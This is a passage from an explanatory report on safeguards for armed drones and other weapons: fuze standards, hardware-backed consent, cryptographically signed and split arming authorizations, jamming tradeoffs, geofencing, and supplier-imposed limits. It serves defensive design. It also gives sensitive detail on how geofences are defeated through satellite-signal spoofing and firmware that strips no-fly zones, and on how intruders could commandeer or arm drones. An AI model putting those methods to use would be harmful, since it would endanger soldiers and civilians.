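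Such messages are a problem because fuze engineers distinguish an environment, which is a physical condition that the fuze itself senses, from an event, which is something a person or machine does, such as sending a launch command. Lalbahadur's quiz for fuze designers includes an example he treats as invalid, in which the fuze receives a launch signal, detects that a cable has disconnected, and then accepts a report from the munition's guidance computer that the munition has accelerated. The possible objections he lists are that the launch signal and the cable disconnection are events, and that the fuze has not sensed the acceleration itself. The same objections apply when a drone's flight computer reports a take-off to the fuze.

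Janow describes several other requirements in the draft that affect drones:

- **Isolation.** The control of the safety features must be separate from the munition's other functions. If that is technically impossible, any shared component, including software, counts as part of the fuze and must meet the same standard. The developer must also justify the exception to the reviewers. A flight computer that supplies an arming signal would bring its own software into the safety review.
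- **Dedicated logic.** Components that control arming must do nothing else. Designs without a physical barrier need at least two separate logic devices, which are the chips that decide whether to release a safety feature.
- **Energy.** Designers should prefer energy that the launch itself generates over energy stored beforehand. A battery-powered drone carries its energy with it, so its developers have to show that no failure of that source would break the permitted rates.
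- **Software.** If software directly controls a safety feature, the developer must analyse and test it to show that no credible fault in the software or hardware can compromise that feature.

The published 2017 edition adds a paragraph on logic devices, but the detailed guidance is in a separate document, JOTP-051, which dates from February 2012, before small armed drones were common. Ostar-Exel and Picinic, who work in the Army's fuze management office, report that a revision is in progress. They list unmanned munitions, AI and new logic devices among the technologies driving changes to the standards.

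### Standard fuzes for small drones and improvised ones

The Army has worked on drone fuzes for at least a decade. Kowal (2016), in *Picatinny patent for 'smart fuze' enables drone to attack improvised explosive devices*, describes a fuze that an operator arms by sending an "ARM" command through the ground control station after seeing a valid target. The fuze then sends confirmation that it is ready. Arming by command suits a drone that may search for an hour and return without attacking, but it also means that a message arms the weapon.

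Demand for such fuzes rose sharply after the Pentagon's July 2025 memorandum on drones, which told weapons boards to respond within 30 days to requests to arm small drones. In response, the fuze authorities issued JOTP-057, guidance on remotely controlled fuzing systems that is meant to help developers deliver "safe and recoverable" systems for armed drones. The guidance is optional for some weapons, whereas MIL-STD-1316 is mandatory. A matching NATO standard, STANAG 4809, was due for ratification in September 2026.

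Army engineers at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey are also building HEX, an electronic safe-and-arm device described in Barth's *Drone Dominance ‘R’ Us* (2026). HEX recognizes which warhead a soldier has attached and adjusts its safety and firing settings to match. It arms in a fixed sequence and guides the operator through the steps with prompts in their goggles. HEX follows CLIK, a common interface standard that lets companies build warheads that fit many drones and that the Army plans to transition in 2027, according to the U.S. Army's *Picatinny Arsenal hosts Picatinny CLIK Industry Day to advance UAS payload integration*.

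Automatic recognition of the warhead reduces the chance that a tired soldier chooses the wrong settings. It also makes safety depend on identifying the warhead correctly, because an error could give a large warhead the safety distance of a small one. Designers therefore have to protect the identification as carefully as the arming signals.

The National Armaments Consortium, a group of more than 1,200 organizations, is working with the Army on standard fuzes. Its director, Ben Harris, compared the goal to the rail on which soldiers mount sights and lights on nearly any rifle. In DefenseScoop's *Armaments consortium to help speed, standardize drone fuze production* (2026), he said he expected the government to "jealously focus on safety" and industry to warn that strict rules slow production. He thought modified versions of existing, approved systems could be ready in 12 months, but new fuzes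 for larger munitions would be more complicated.

A standard fuze could save reviewers from starting over with every drone, which is probably the only way to answer so many requests in 30 days. But a design error in the fuze would be present in every drone that used it, creating a new kind of common-cause failure.

In Ukraine, by contrast, soldiers and volunteers have armed many small drones in workshops, often with munitions made for other weapons. The original fuze of a rocket-propelled grenade, for example, arms during a rocket launch, which a drone does not provide, so the workshops have had to improvise. Some of these drones may have only one safeguard, like the fuzes of a century ago, and that may be only the care of the person loading the warhead. No public accident rate appears to exist for them, so outsiders cannot tell how far they fall short of one in a million. An army under attack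 may reasonably accept a higher risk to its drone crews if it would otherwise have no drones, but an army in peacetime has much less reason to, because its soldiers will spend far more time storing drones and training with them than using them to attack.

### Why a compliant fuze does not stop commandeering

A launch produces the same physical conditions whoever orders it. If an intruder sends a forged order and the drone takes off, its speed, height and time in flight match those of a genuine mission, so the safety features release and the fuze arms. The same happens when a soldier launches a drone without authority, or when an enemy finds an intact one and flies it.

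The fuze is even less of an obstacle to someone who takes over a drone in flight. The failure rates in *MIL-STD-1316E* covered the munition's life up to safe separation, or until "friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection". After that, the warhead is supposed to explode when the target sensor or the operator triggers it. An intruder who then turns the drone back towards its owners puts friendly forces at risk again, but the safety features have already released. Remote arming changes this only if the intruder cannot send the arming command. If a drone accepts unauthenticated commands, anyone who can send it flight commands can probably send the arming command too.

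A good fuze also does not prevent an enemy from reusing the airframe, because the enemy can rebuild a captured bomber and load it with their own munitions and fuzes.

A fuze may still help against an intruder who wants to detonate drones in storage. Suppose malicious software spreads through the flight computers of a thousand drones in a depot and orders every warhead to explode. The order fails if each fuze has to sense a launch for itself, because software cannot make a stored drone fly. But if the fuze relies on the flight computer to report that the drone is airborne, the same software can send both the false report and the order to explode. The one-in-a-million calculation assumes that faults occur independently and by chance, whereas an intruder causes them together on purpose. The relevant probability is then the chance that someone compromises the flight computer, which could be far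 higher.

Approval by a fuze board therefore does not show that a weapon is secure. The foreword to MIL-STD-1316F mentions cybersecurity only as "advisory guidance" in the notes at the end of the standard. Compliance with the standard is good evidence of the system safety that the Directive requires, but weak evidence of anti-tamper protection or cybersecurity.

At least one safety feature in a drone's fuze should depend on a condition that the fuze measures with its own sensor, and neither the command link nor the flight computer should be able to change that measurement. The fuze should either reject all new software or require the same signatures as the rest of the drone. Testers should take full control of the flight computer on a grounded drone with an inert warhead and try to arm the fuze from there. These measures would keep a hostile program from setting off a warhead in a depot,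 but they would not stop the fuze from arming after an unauthorized launch. Preventing that requires something the launch itself does not supply, such as a coded authorization that the fuze checks before it arms.

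## Requiring a human act before the weapon can fire

A fuze arms after any launch, no matter who ordered it, so designers can add a condition that only an authorized person can meet. That person's approval has to reach the weapon in a form that neither an intruder nor the drone's own software can produce.

### Confirmation on a screen and consent in hardware

Suppose a ground station displays a target and a box labelled "Confirm strike". When the operator touches the box, the screen registers the position of the touch and a program sends the order to fire. An intruder who controls the computer can send that order without the operator, and the drone receives the same message. The station's log will also show a confirmation, because the same computer writes it.

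Replacing the box with a physical button doesn't help if the computer reads the button. A trigger on a control stick, for example, may only send a signal to the computer, and software can produce the same signal when nobody has pulled the trigger.

With hardware consent, the computer can request approval for a strike but cannot grant it. The button connects to a separate chip that holds the key for approving strikes, and the chip uses the key only when someone presses the button, which the computer cannot do. Some banks give customers a card reader with its own keypad for the same reason, so malicious software on a customer's computer can request a payment but cannot type the PIN.

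The chip also needs a small screen of its own. Otherwise an intruder could show the operator one target on the main display and send the chip a different one to approve. On the chip's screen, the operator can check which weapon the approval covers, where it applies and when it expires. The approval then proves that a person authorized the strike, but not that the person had accurate information about the target.

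The firing path is the circuit that carries energy to the fuze's starting charge. If the computer that runs the drone's mission software operates every switch in that circuit, whoever controls the computer can detonate the warhead once the fuze has sensed a launch. Designers can add another switch that only a separate arming chip can close. Testers can check this switch by taking over the computers and trying to close the firing path without anyone pressing the button.

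### How cryptographic arming works

An approval given at a ground station has to cross a radio link and a computer that may both be in hostile hands. Cryptographic arming solves this by making the approval a signed message that the arming chip verifies for itself:

1. Before a unit receives the weapon, a workshop loads the arming chip with a serial number and the public keys of the officers who may authorize its use.
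2. For each flight, the chip generates a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old authorization.
3. A planner drafts the authorization. It might allow weapon 4127 to arm within two kilometres of a given point between 14:00 and 14:40.
4. An officer reads these terms on the separate screen and presses the button. The officer's device signs the terms together with the random number.
5. The authorization travels to the drone by any available route, even through the mission computer. If anyone changes a single digit on the way, the signature no longer matches.
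6. The arming chip checks the signature, the serial number and the random number, and compares the time and the drone's position with the permitted limits.
7. If everything matches, the chip closes its switch. It opens the switch again when the period ends or the drone leaves the area.

Without a valid authorization, the firing path stays open and no energy reaches the fuze, even if the mission computer flies the drone to a target and sends an attack command. Closing the path does not fire the weapon by itself, because the fuze must also sense the launch and the drone must find its target.

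Because of these limits, someone who copies the authorization above can use it only with weapon 4127, in one place and for 40 minutes. An order containing only "arm" might work on any weapon that accepts the officer's key. The chip needs its own clock and, if possible, its own way to determine position, because a compromised mission computer could otherwise falsely report that the drone was over the target at 14:10.

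Someone who holds the weapon and can rewire it can also bypass a simple on-off switch. Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015), a study of controls for portable anti-aircraft missiles, recommends that the authorization carry data the missile needs to hit its target, such as guidance settings. A thief who bypassed the check would then have a missile that could not steer properly. A drone could similarly store part of its targeting software encrypted and receive the key with the authorization.

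Permissive action links on American nuclear weapons prevent arming until someone enters the right code. Small Arms Survey knew of no case in which an unauthorized user had detonated a nuclear weapon. No conventional drone is publicly known to use the whole sequence above, but several conventional weapons use parts of it.

### Operator consent in the Spider system

Spider is a US Army system of networked munitions that serves many of the same purposes as older antipersonnel mines. Soldiers set up as many as 63 control units by hand, each holding up to six small grenade launchers, so one operator may control 378 launchers. The units shoot out tripwires. Touching one only alerts the operator at a remote control station, who decides whether to fire, whereas touching an ordinary mine's tripwire sets off the mine.

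The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, concluded in February 2012 that Spider gave soldiers "man-in-the-loop" control that earlier antipersonnel systems lacked. An operator can fire one munition or several at once from up to four kilometres away. An earlier version also let the operator, with permission, set the munitions to respond to intruders automatically, but the Army removed that function. Removing it protects better than forbidding it, because an unauthorized person who reaches the control station has no automatic mode to turn on.

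Spider is in service. It reached operational capability in fiscal year 2011, and the Army approved its full release in 2013, according to a later report by DOT&E. In October 2018, an engineer platoon at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, tested an upgrade that replaced the control unit on 16 missions, but the Army then delayed the upgrade's full release, according to DOT&E's *Spider Increment 1A M7E1 Network Command Munition*.

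Spider's original control station was a rugged laptop with a touchscreen, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider*. If the laptop sent the order to fire through software alone, an intruder who took over the laptop could have fired without the operator. Spider is therefore a good precedent for keeping a munition from choosing its own targets, but a weaker one for keeping an intruder from firing it.

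### Coded controls on shoulder-fired missiles

Governments have long wanted locks on portable anti-aircraft missiles because the missiles are small, powerful and easy to smuggle. In the 1980s the United States delivered several hundred Stinger missiles to Afghan resistance groups. It later offered $100,000 or more for each one returned and got back only a few dozen, according to Small Arms Survey.

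Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates arms export controls, have agreed to build launch controls into newly designed missiles as the technology becomes available, provided the controls do not make the missiles less effective for their legal users. Small Arms Survey wrote in 2015 that no such missile appeared to have secure controls yet.

Poland had exported missiles with a coded lock eight years earlier. The War Zone's *Poland Sold Shoulder-Fired Anti-Aircraft Missiles With Coded Locks To Prevent Unauthorized Use* describes two launch tubes and a grip, the reusable firing handle, that Ukrainian forces recovered in the Donbas in 2014 or 2015. Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, matched them to Grom missiles that Poland sold to Georgia in 2007. The Polish government told the group that Groms have individual starting codes to prevent unauthorized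 use.

It is unclear how well the lock worked. One tube had its battery unit attached but no missile, which suggests someone had fired it. The lock may have been easy to bypass, or whoever captured the missile may have obtained the code with it. Alternatively, a Georgian soldier may have fired it legitimately before the tube changed hands. The War Zone adds that the CIA reportedly explored controls based on area and time, but there is no public evidence that it put them into service.

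A lock that suits one weapon may not suit another, as Small Arms Survey's analysis of the Stinger missile shows. A Stinger's battery lasts 45 seconds, and its operators train to activate, track and fire within ten seconds. A satellite receiver that has been switched off in storage can take about 15 minutes to work out its position, so the missile cannot check at launch whether it is in a permitted area. Small Arms Survey suggests that the missile could instead get only the time from the satellites, which is much quicker, and compare it with a stored expiry date that soldiers would renew every few days at a field facility.

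An armed drone avoids most of this difficulty because it has power throughout its flight and its satellite receiver is usually already running. An authorization can therefore cover a single flight, whereas a Stinger crew waiting for an aircraft needs one that lasts for days.

The other burdens apply to drones as much as to missiles. An army needs equipment to create, deliver and replace authorizations, and staff to run it. Small Arms Survey expects this infrastructure to be harder to build than the lock, and thinks deciding who may authorize what could be harder still. If soldiers store a missile and the device that unlocks it in the same crate, a thief who takes the crate gets both.

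Designers also have to decide how the weapon should respond to wrong codes. If it destroys itself after several errors, a thief can't use it, but a tired soldier could destroy it by mistake. This problem arises mainly with codes short enough to type. Nobody can guess a 64-byte digital signature, so a weapon that checks signatures can safely ignore any number of wrong ones.

### Kill switches for exported weapons

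The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain proposed a broader control, kill switches, in *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, published in Scientific American in November 2014. That summer the insurgent group ISIS had captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and the American-supplied equipment of three Iraqi army divisions, including M1 Abrams tanks. It used these weapons to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish defenders. Zittrain asked why owners could disable a stolen phone but not a stolen tank.

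If a weapon can be disabled by a remote signal, a thief can shield it from that signal. Zittrain's simpler alternative is a weapon that stops working after a set date unless it receives a coded renewal, which satellites would send routinely until somebody reported the weapon stolen. On Slashdot, in *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons*, he suggested that a tank might need a renewal every six months or so, signed by the country that owns it and received by satellite or typed in by hand. When Popular Science asked him in *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* how this could work on battlefields without phone towers, he pointed to drones that already take orders from bases thousands of miles away.

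If tanks need renewal every six months and thieves seize them at random points in the cycle, the tanks keep working for three months on average. ISIS used its captured equipment against the dam within the same summer, so many of its tanks might still have been running. A shorter cycle would disable stolen weapons sooner, but it would leave a legitimate army less margin if it lost contact with the satellites.

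Zittrain raised most of the objections himself. A kill switch might fail when its owner needs it, or an enemy might hack it and disable weapons during a battle. Armies let tank crews start their vehicles without a key because soldiers lose keys in combat, and they could lose a renewal code too. Some buyers would turn to other suppliers. Governments might also export more weapons because they trusted the switch, which would leave everyone worse off if it proved easy to bypass.

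The danger of hacking depends on the design. If a signal can shut down a tank, one stolen key might let an enemy stop a whole fleet at once, a common-cause failure. If the tank instead needs renewals to keep working, an enemy without the key can only block the signal and wait for the last renewal to expire.

Zittrain considered whether the buyer, the supplying government or the United Nations Security Council should hold the switch. If the supplier held it, weapons would become a service that the supplier could withdraw. Buyers already suspect that suppliers have this power. The War Zone mentions long-standing reports that the United States can remotely ground Pakistan's F-16 fighters, and Zittrain repeated a report that Britain obtained codes from France to disable Argentina's Exocet missiles in the Falklands War. Such reports can make buyers wary even if they are untrue. The White House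 memorandum of June 2026 rules out such a power over American military AI systems, and foreign buyers can reasonably want the same protection. An exporter who wants customers is safest giving the buyer the keys, but then has no control over how the buyer uses the weapon.

Others object that the switches are expensive. Modern Diplomacy's *The Programmable Diplomatic Kill Switch* (2017) argues that their price matters less as weapons become more costly, from anti-tank weapons and Stingers to strategic drones. By the same reasoning, the objection is strongest for attritable drones, which a force expects to lose.

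| Control | Status in late 2026 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Operator consent for every Spider munition | In service | Whether an intruder in the control station could imitate it |
| Starting codes on Grom missiles | Supplied to Georgia in 2007 | How easily a captor could bypass them |
| Time and area limits on shoulder-fired missiles | Proposed; the CIA reportedly explored them | Start-up delay and the work of renewing codes |
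| Expiry and renewal for exported tanks and missiles | Proposed | Who holds the keys |
| Arming chip that checks a signed authorization for one drone, area and period | Proposed; no public example known | Jamming, if the authorization must arrive in flight |

### Requiring two officers out of three

If one officer can authorize a strike alone, an intruder needs only that officer's device and consent, and a corrupt officer needs nobody else. Split authorization requires several people. Armed forces already use it to guard stored weapons. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which administers American arms sales, requires two padlocks on the doors of certain storage buildings, with the keys held separately so that nobody can enter without a second authorized person. It also forbids master keys. Designers of arming systems should copy that ban, because an emergency code that works alone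 would let one person arm the weapon.

Requiring signatures from two particular officers is risky in combat, since either may be asleep, cut off or dead. A two-of-three rule still works when one officer is unavailable. The arming chip holds three officers' public keys and closes its switch only if two of them have signed the same authorization. The second signature adds negligible delay, even on a slow radio link.

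Suppose that each officer has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, meaning that an enemy controls the officer's approval or the officer is willing to misuse it. Misuse then requires two or three compromised officers. If the chances are independent, the probability is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03 percent.

Now suppose that each officer is unreachable 10 percent of the time. The authorization fails if two or three are unreachable at once:

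3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 percent.

Compared with relying on one officer, the rule makes misuse about 34 times less likely and failure less than a third as likely. Most other rules reduce one risk but increase the other.

| Signatures required | Chance that misuse is possible | Chance that authorization fails |
|---|---|---|
| One officer, no substitute | 1% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.1% |
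| Two of two | 0.01% | 19% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 27% |

As with a fuze's safety features, the calculation depends heavily on the risks to each officer being independent. Suppose a single attack also has a 0.5 percent chance of compromising all three officers, perhaps through a flaw in the device they all use. The chance of misuse rises from 0.03 percent to about 0.53 percent, and most of the benefit disappears. Officers who work in one room, log in to one network and carry identical devices may all be compromised by the same attack. Placing them in different headquarters with devices from different makers helps, but it complicates supply and training. No automated system should hold more than one of the three keys, or be able to trigger a signature on another officer's device.

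The rule also does not help when the three officers are honest but see the same false report, since they may all approve the same wrong target.

### When the enemy jams the link

Live consent, in which a person approves each attack shortly before it happens, gives an enemy an easy defence. Jamming the approval signal keeps the weapon from arming, and the enemy does not have to break any code. Two-of-three authorization offers little protection against jamming, since a jammer near the target cuts the drone off from all three officers at once. Soldiers who rely on the weapon may die if it does not work.

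Live consent can also take too long. If an officer needs 20 seconds to judge each request, answering one request from each of 300 drones takes 100 minutes. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds. American doctrine is moving away from approval of each action. A revision approved in April 2026 envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

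The best reply to the jamming objection is to load the authorization before launch. Officers sign the terms while the drone is on the ground, often over a cable, and the arming chip stores them. In flight, the chip only has to compare the time and position with the limits in those terms. Jamming the command link cannot disarm the weapon, although an attack on its satellite navigation still might. A pre-loaded authorization also fits the Directive's limits on time and area.

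Loading the authorization early means the officers' judgment may be out of date by the time of the attack. If the drone flies for an hour to reach its area, they approved the strike at least an hour earlier, and a bus full of civilians may have arrived since. They can withdraw their approval only if an abort order gets through, and the jammer may block it.

Protection against commandeering also weakens. Once the chip has a valid authorization, it will close the switch within the permitted area and period, no matter who controls the mission computer. An intruder who takes over the drone in flight cannot make it attack a city 50 kilometres away, but can choose another target inside the area. With live consent, the intruder would also need fresh approval from the officers.

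An intruder therefore gains more when the authorization covers a larger area or a longer time. An authorization covering a one-kilometre radius for 15 minutes lets the weapon arm within 0.8 square-kilometre-hours. One covering a ten-kilometre radius for six hours allows about 1,900, roughly 2,400 times as many. A commander who expects jamming and uncertain targets will be tempted to ask for the broader authorization.

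The terms of a pre-loaded authorization can also describe the target narrowly or broadly. Authorizing an attack on one particular radar would comply with the Department of Defense's 2012 ban on choosing new targets once the link is lost, but authorizing an attack on any radar in a valley would not. The arming chip can usually check the time and place by itself, but it relies on the mission computer, which the intruder may control, to recognize the radar.

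Officers can keep some control over an attack in a jammed area by approving it at the last point where the link still works. Suppose a drone flies for an hour and enters heavy jamming five minutes before its target. If the officers sign a ten-minute authorization just before the drone enters the jamming, their judgment is about five minutes old at the moment of attack, rather than the hour it would be if they had signed at launch. Without their signatures, the drone cannot arm and follows its lost-link routine. The enemy can respond by jamming farther out, but that requires more transmitters or more power, which makes the transmitters easier to find.

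The Directive's principle that protection should match the consequences of misuse can help designers decide when to require human authorization. A weapon with a large warhead and a range of hundreds of kilometres justifies requiring it as late as the communications link allows, even if some missions fail as a result. An intruder could do much less harm with a small munition that can fly for ten minutes, so authorization before launch may be enough.

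Whichever method a force uses, its commanders may come to treat the signature as a formality. The cryptography does not stop two officers from signing authorizations for every drone in a depot, valid for a month across an entire front. The arming chip would accept them all, and the signatures would no longer show that anyone had approved a particular attack. Designers can prevent this by building limits into the chip, so that it rejects any authorization that lasts longer than one flight or covers more than a set area, whoever signed it.

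## Limiting where and for how long a weapon works

The arming chip described above will not arm a weapon outside the area and period that officers have signed for. Other limits need no signature. A drone's own systems may keep it inside a boundary, a supplier may restrict where its equipment works, and every drone eventually runs out of power. The Directive requires engagements to stay within an intended time and area. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the Directive's 2012 edition, takes this to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

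A limit stops an intruder only if the intruder cannot remove it. That depends on whether the limit is a software setting or a physical property of the weapon, and on whether the intruder has possession of the weapon.

### How a geofence works

Geofencing software stores the permitted area as a polygon on a map, with a minimum and maximum altitude. It can also store forbidden areas within the permitted one, such as a town. During flight, the software repeatedly estimates the drone's position and checks which side of each boundary the drone is on. One common method is to draw a line from the drone's position in any direction and count the polygon edges it crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside the polygon.

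A moving drone cannot stop instantly, so the software has to act before the drone reaches the edge. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, describe a NASA prototype called Safeguard that uses three boundaries:

- **Hard boundary.** The drone must never cross this line.
- **Terminate boundary.** This lies on the permitted side of the hard boundary, at the farthest distance the drone could travel after its motors lost power. When the drone reaches it, Safeguard signals that the flight must end.
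- **Warning boundary.** This lies farther back, at an adjustable multiple of the same distance. Safeguard alerts the pilot or autopilot, who still has room to turn.

If a small multi-rotor drone loses power while flying at 20 metres per second and a height of 100 metres, it would fall for about 4.5 seconds and travel 90 metres forward, ignoring air resistance. The terminate boundary is then 90 metres from the hard one, and with a multiple of two, the warning comes at 180 metres. Winged drones are harder to contain because they glide. One that moves ten metres forward for each metre it drops could travel ten kilometres from a height of 1,000 metres, so cutting its engine near the boundary would not be enough.

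Ending an armed drone's flight brings its warhead down on whatever is below. Designers can reduce this danger with two geofences, a small one for arming and a larger one for flight. A drone that leaves the small one loses the ability to arm, and its flight ends only if it also leaves the larger one.

A geofence has two main weak points, the position signal it trusts and the software that enforces it.

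### The position signal

An attacker can defeat a geofence without altering its software by sending the drone false satellite signals. If the signals shift the drone's estimated position ten kilometres to the west, it can leave its permitted area while its software still places it inside. The Texas team brought down a hovering helicopter with counterfeit signals, also without altering any software. Dill and colleagues report that most geofences rely on satellite positioning, which cannot guarantee an accurate position by itself even without an attacker, because buildings block and reflect the signals.

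Inertial navigation works out the position by adding up every acceleration and turn since take-off. Nobody can forge this by radio, but small errors accumulate. If a cheap sensor misreads acceleration by a thousandth of the force of gravity, the error in position is roughly

½ × 0.0098 m/s² × time²

which is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Better sensors drift much more slowly, but they cost more and usually weigh more.

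Terrain-based navigation compares the ground below with a stored map, using a camera or a radar that measures height. It does not depend on a distant transmitter that an enemy could imitate. It works badly over water and flat fields, and cameras work poorly in fog and darkness. Heavy shelling can also change the landscape so much that it no longer matches the map.

A drone that cross-checks these systems, as the Texas helicopter did not, can still miss a false position. After ten minutes with the cheap sensor above, a position one kilometre from the truth would fall within the expected drift and raise no alarm. Designers can allow for this by shrinking the geofence as uncertainty grows. If the permitted radius is ten kilometres and the possible error is 1.8 kilometres, the weapon should treat 8.2 kilometres as the edge.

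Designers must also decide what a weapon does when it cannot determine its position. If it acts as though it is outside the geofence, it is safer against an intruder, but an enemy can stop it with a jammer. If it acts as though it is inside, it keeps working, but jamming then defeats the geofence. For a drone with a large warhead and long range, losing some missions to jamming is probably less harmful than letting an intruder use it outside the geofence.

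### Flight software or an independent cut-off

Most commercial geofences are part of the autopilot and share its sensors, processor and operating system. Dill and colleagues point out that if the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too. They cite the MQ-8 Fire Scout, a US Navy helicopter drone that stopped responding to commands during a test on 2 August 2010 and entered protected airspace around Washington. An intruder who takes over the autopilot can also switch off the geofence.

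Safeguard is a separate device with its own satellite receiver, motion sensors and altimeter. It can warn the autopilot and trigger a mechanism that cuts power to the motors. Its designers kept it simple so that they could check it much more thoroughly than an autopilot. They wrote formal specifications for its main functions and proved that many of the underlying calculations were correct. The proofs assume exact numbers, but processors round them, so the team also compared the code with the specifications at 100,000 test points and checked that any disagreement occurred very close to a boundary.

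Rockets provide a precedent for an independent cut-off. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* describes a self-contained unit that compares a launch vehicle's sensor readings with limits set for the mission and ends the flight if it cannot correct a problem. Its developers expected the work to take one year, but it took four and included hundreds of mandatory tests.

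If an independent cut-off and the autopilot both use satellite signals, the same false signals can mislead both. Safeguard's designers allowed for a second positioning system and tried a network of small ground transmitters. Such a network is practical at a test site, but an army can rarely set up transmitters in enemy territory.

Operators load Safeguard's boundaries from a base station before the flight, so someone who controls the station could load a boundary wide enough to permit almost anything. Dill and colleagues stress that the data must be valid and unaltered since it was created. In a weapon, the cut-off itself should verify a signature on the boundaries, as the arming chip verifies the signature on an authorization.

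Weight is another obstacle. According to Tech Briefs, the Safeguard prototype weighed about one pound (450 grams) before any attempt to make the hardware smaller. That weight would use almost half the payload capacity of a drone that carries one kilogram, but would hardly matter on a large drone.

### No-fly zones on civilian drones

DJI, a Chinese company whose drones both sides use in Ukraine, introduced no-fly zones in 2013. After drones came close to aircraft at New York's Kennedy airport in 2015, Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in America. Fortune (2015) reported that the bill had stalled and that manufacturers seemed willing to deal with the problem themselves. DJI's revised system prevented flight in restricted zones such as Washington, D.C., although people with authorization could ask the company for access. DroneLife (2016) noted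 that DJI still called the system "advisory only".

Some users removed the limits altogether. In July 2023 a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front began publishing tools for Russian troops, and a few weeks later it presented "1001", modified firmware for DJI's Mavic 3 drone. According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*, the firmware lifts the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, lets the drone fly without satellite positioning, and turns off the signal that identifies the drone to detection equipment. After installing 1001, users cannot restore the original firmware.

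The developers distributed the firmware to service centres on specially prepared laptops, called terminals, which received updates from a central server, rather than posting it online. Shakirov thinks they wanted to keep it from civilians and Ukrainians, although there are occasional reports of leaked copies. The group claimed a total of 100,000 modified drones in August 2024, 200,000 in March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May. The last two figures imply about 560 drones a day over that period. The analyst Sam Bendett considers such claims unverifiable, but Shakirov finds them plausible because they amount to only one or two drones per centre per day.

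In July 2025 the group reported that attackers had broken into its servers, put a false message on the terminals and shut the servers down. The group told the centres to disconnect their terminals, which stopped installations but did not affect drones already modified. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that the developers rated the risk of malicious code in the firmware as "extremely low", though they had reason to reassure their users. Nobody had claimed the attack when these accounts appeared, but Shakirov considers Ukrainian intelligence a reasonable guess.

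The attack shows the danger of a single update server. If the intruders had replaced the firmware unnoticed, the service centres might have installed the altered version on hundreds of drones a day. By removing the manufacturer's limits, the developers had made soldiers dependent on a new supplier.

### From blocking to warning

On 13 January 2025 DJI stopped blocking its drones from flying in restricted zones in the United States and began showing a warning instead. It had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier. The affected places include airports, power plants, emergency zones and the White House, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*.

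DJI (2025) said that drone rules were sparse in 2013, but that aviation authorities now publish official zones and enforce them. Under those rules, the operator bears final responsibility. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports that the company's policy chief, Adam Welsh, also pointed to Remote ID, a system in which drones broadcast their identity. In a reply to critics, DJI described geofencing as a voluntary measure that had educated users.

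Remote ID may help the police find a careless hobbyist, but it is weak against someone determined to hide. The "1001" firmware turns off both DJI's own identification signal and the no-fly zones. A weapon that broadcast its position would also be easy for the enemy to find.

DJI's experience suggests that a geofence on hardware the user owns mostly stops people who stray by accident. The owner has the drone, as much time as they need and perhaps a strong reason to remove the limit. Once one group has done the difficult work of removing it, others can install the result on thousands of drones. Signed firmware makes this harder but not impossible.

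Soldiers have less reason to remove a military geofence than drone users had to remove DJI's. DJI's zones protected airports and prisons from the user, who gained nothing by keeping them, whereas an army's geofence protects its own troops and civilians it has a duty to spare. That changes when the geofence stops soldiers from attacking something they want to hit. Evaluators can count a well-built geofence as protection against mistakes and remote intruders, but should not expect it to do much against a captor or buyer who wants to remove it.

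### Limits that a supplier sets

Suppliers have also restricted weapons they handed over to another army. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had modified the HIMARS launchers it sent to Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles, even if Ukraine bought some elsewhere. These truck-mounted launchers normally fire rockets with a range of about 80 kilometres, but unmodified ones can also fire missiles that reach 300. An unnamed American official told the Journal that the purpose was to reduce the risk of escalation with Russia, according to DW. The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* reported that by late November the United States had sent or planned to send 38 launchers.

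The Hill's *US secretly modified HIMARS for Ukraine* says the Pentagon made the weapons "unable to fire into Russia". That is an overstatement, because the reported change restricted only the type of missile, and a launcher near the border could still reach Russian territory with its ordinary rockets. The analyst Gustav Gressel told DW that the United States could reverse the change. It is not publicly known whether the limit was a software setting or a physical alteration, so outsiders cannot judge how easily Ukraine could have removed it.

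SpaceX, the American company that runs the Starlink satellite internet service, can limit where many drones work because they need Starlink to stay in contact with their pilots. According to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026), the service does not operate in Russia, and SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, once ordered it switched off in Crimea to prevent a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Russian troops nevertheless used smuggled terminals, and from autumn 2025 they mounted them on cheap Molniya-2 drones, which could then hunt targets 20 to 80 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines.

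Early in 2026, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals in two ways. First, it imposed a speed limit. Meduza reports that a terminal restarted if it moved faster than 90 km/h for two minutes, while the Jamestown Foundation gives the limit as 75 km/h. According to The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* (2026), the limit was just below the cruising speed of Russian strike drones. Second, SpaceX introduced a "whitelist" and deactivated any terminal in Ukraine that its user had not registered with the Ukrainian authorities.

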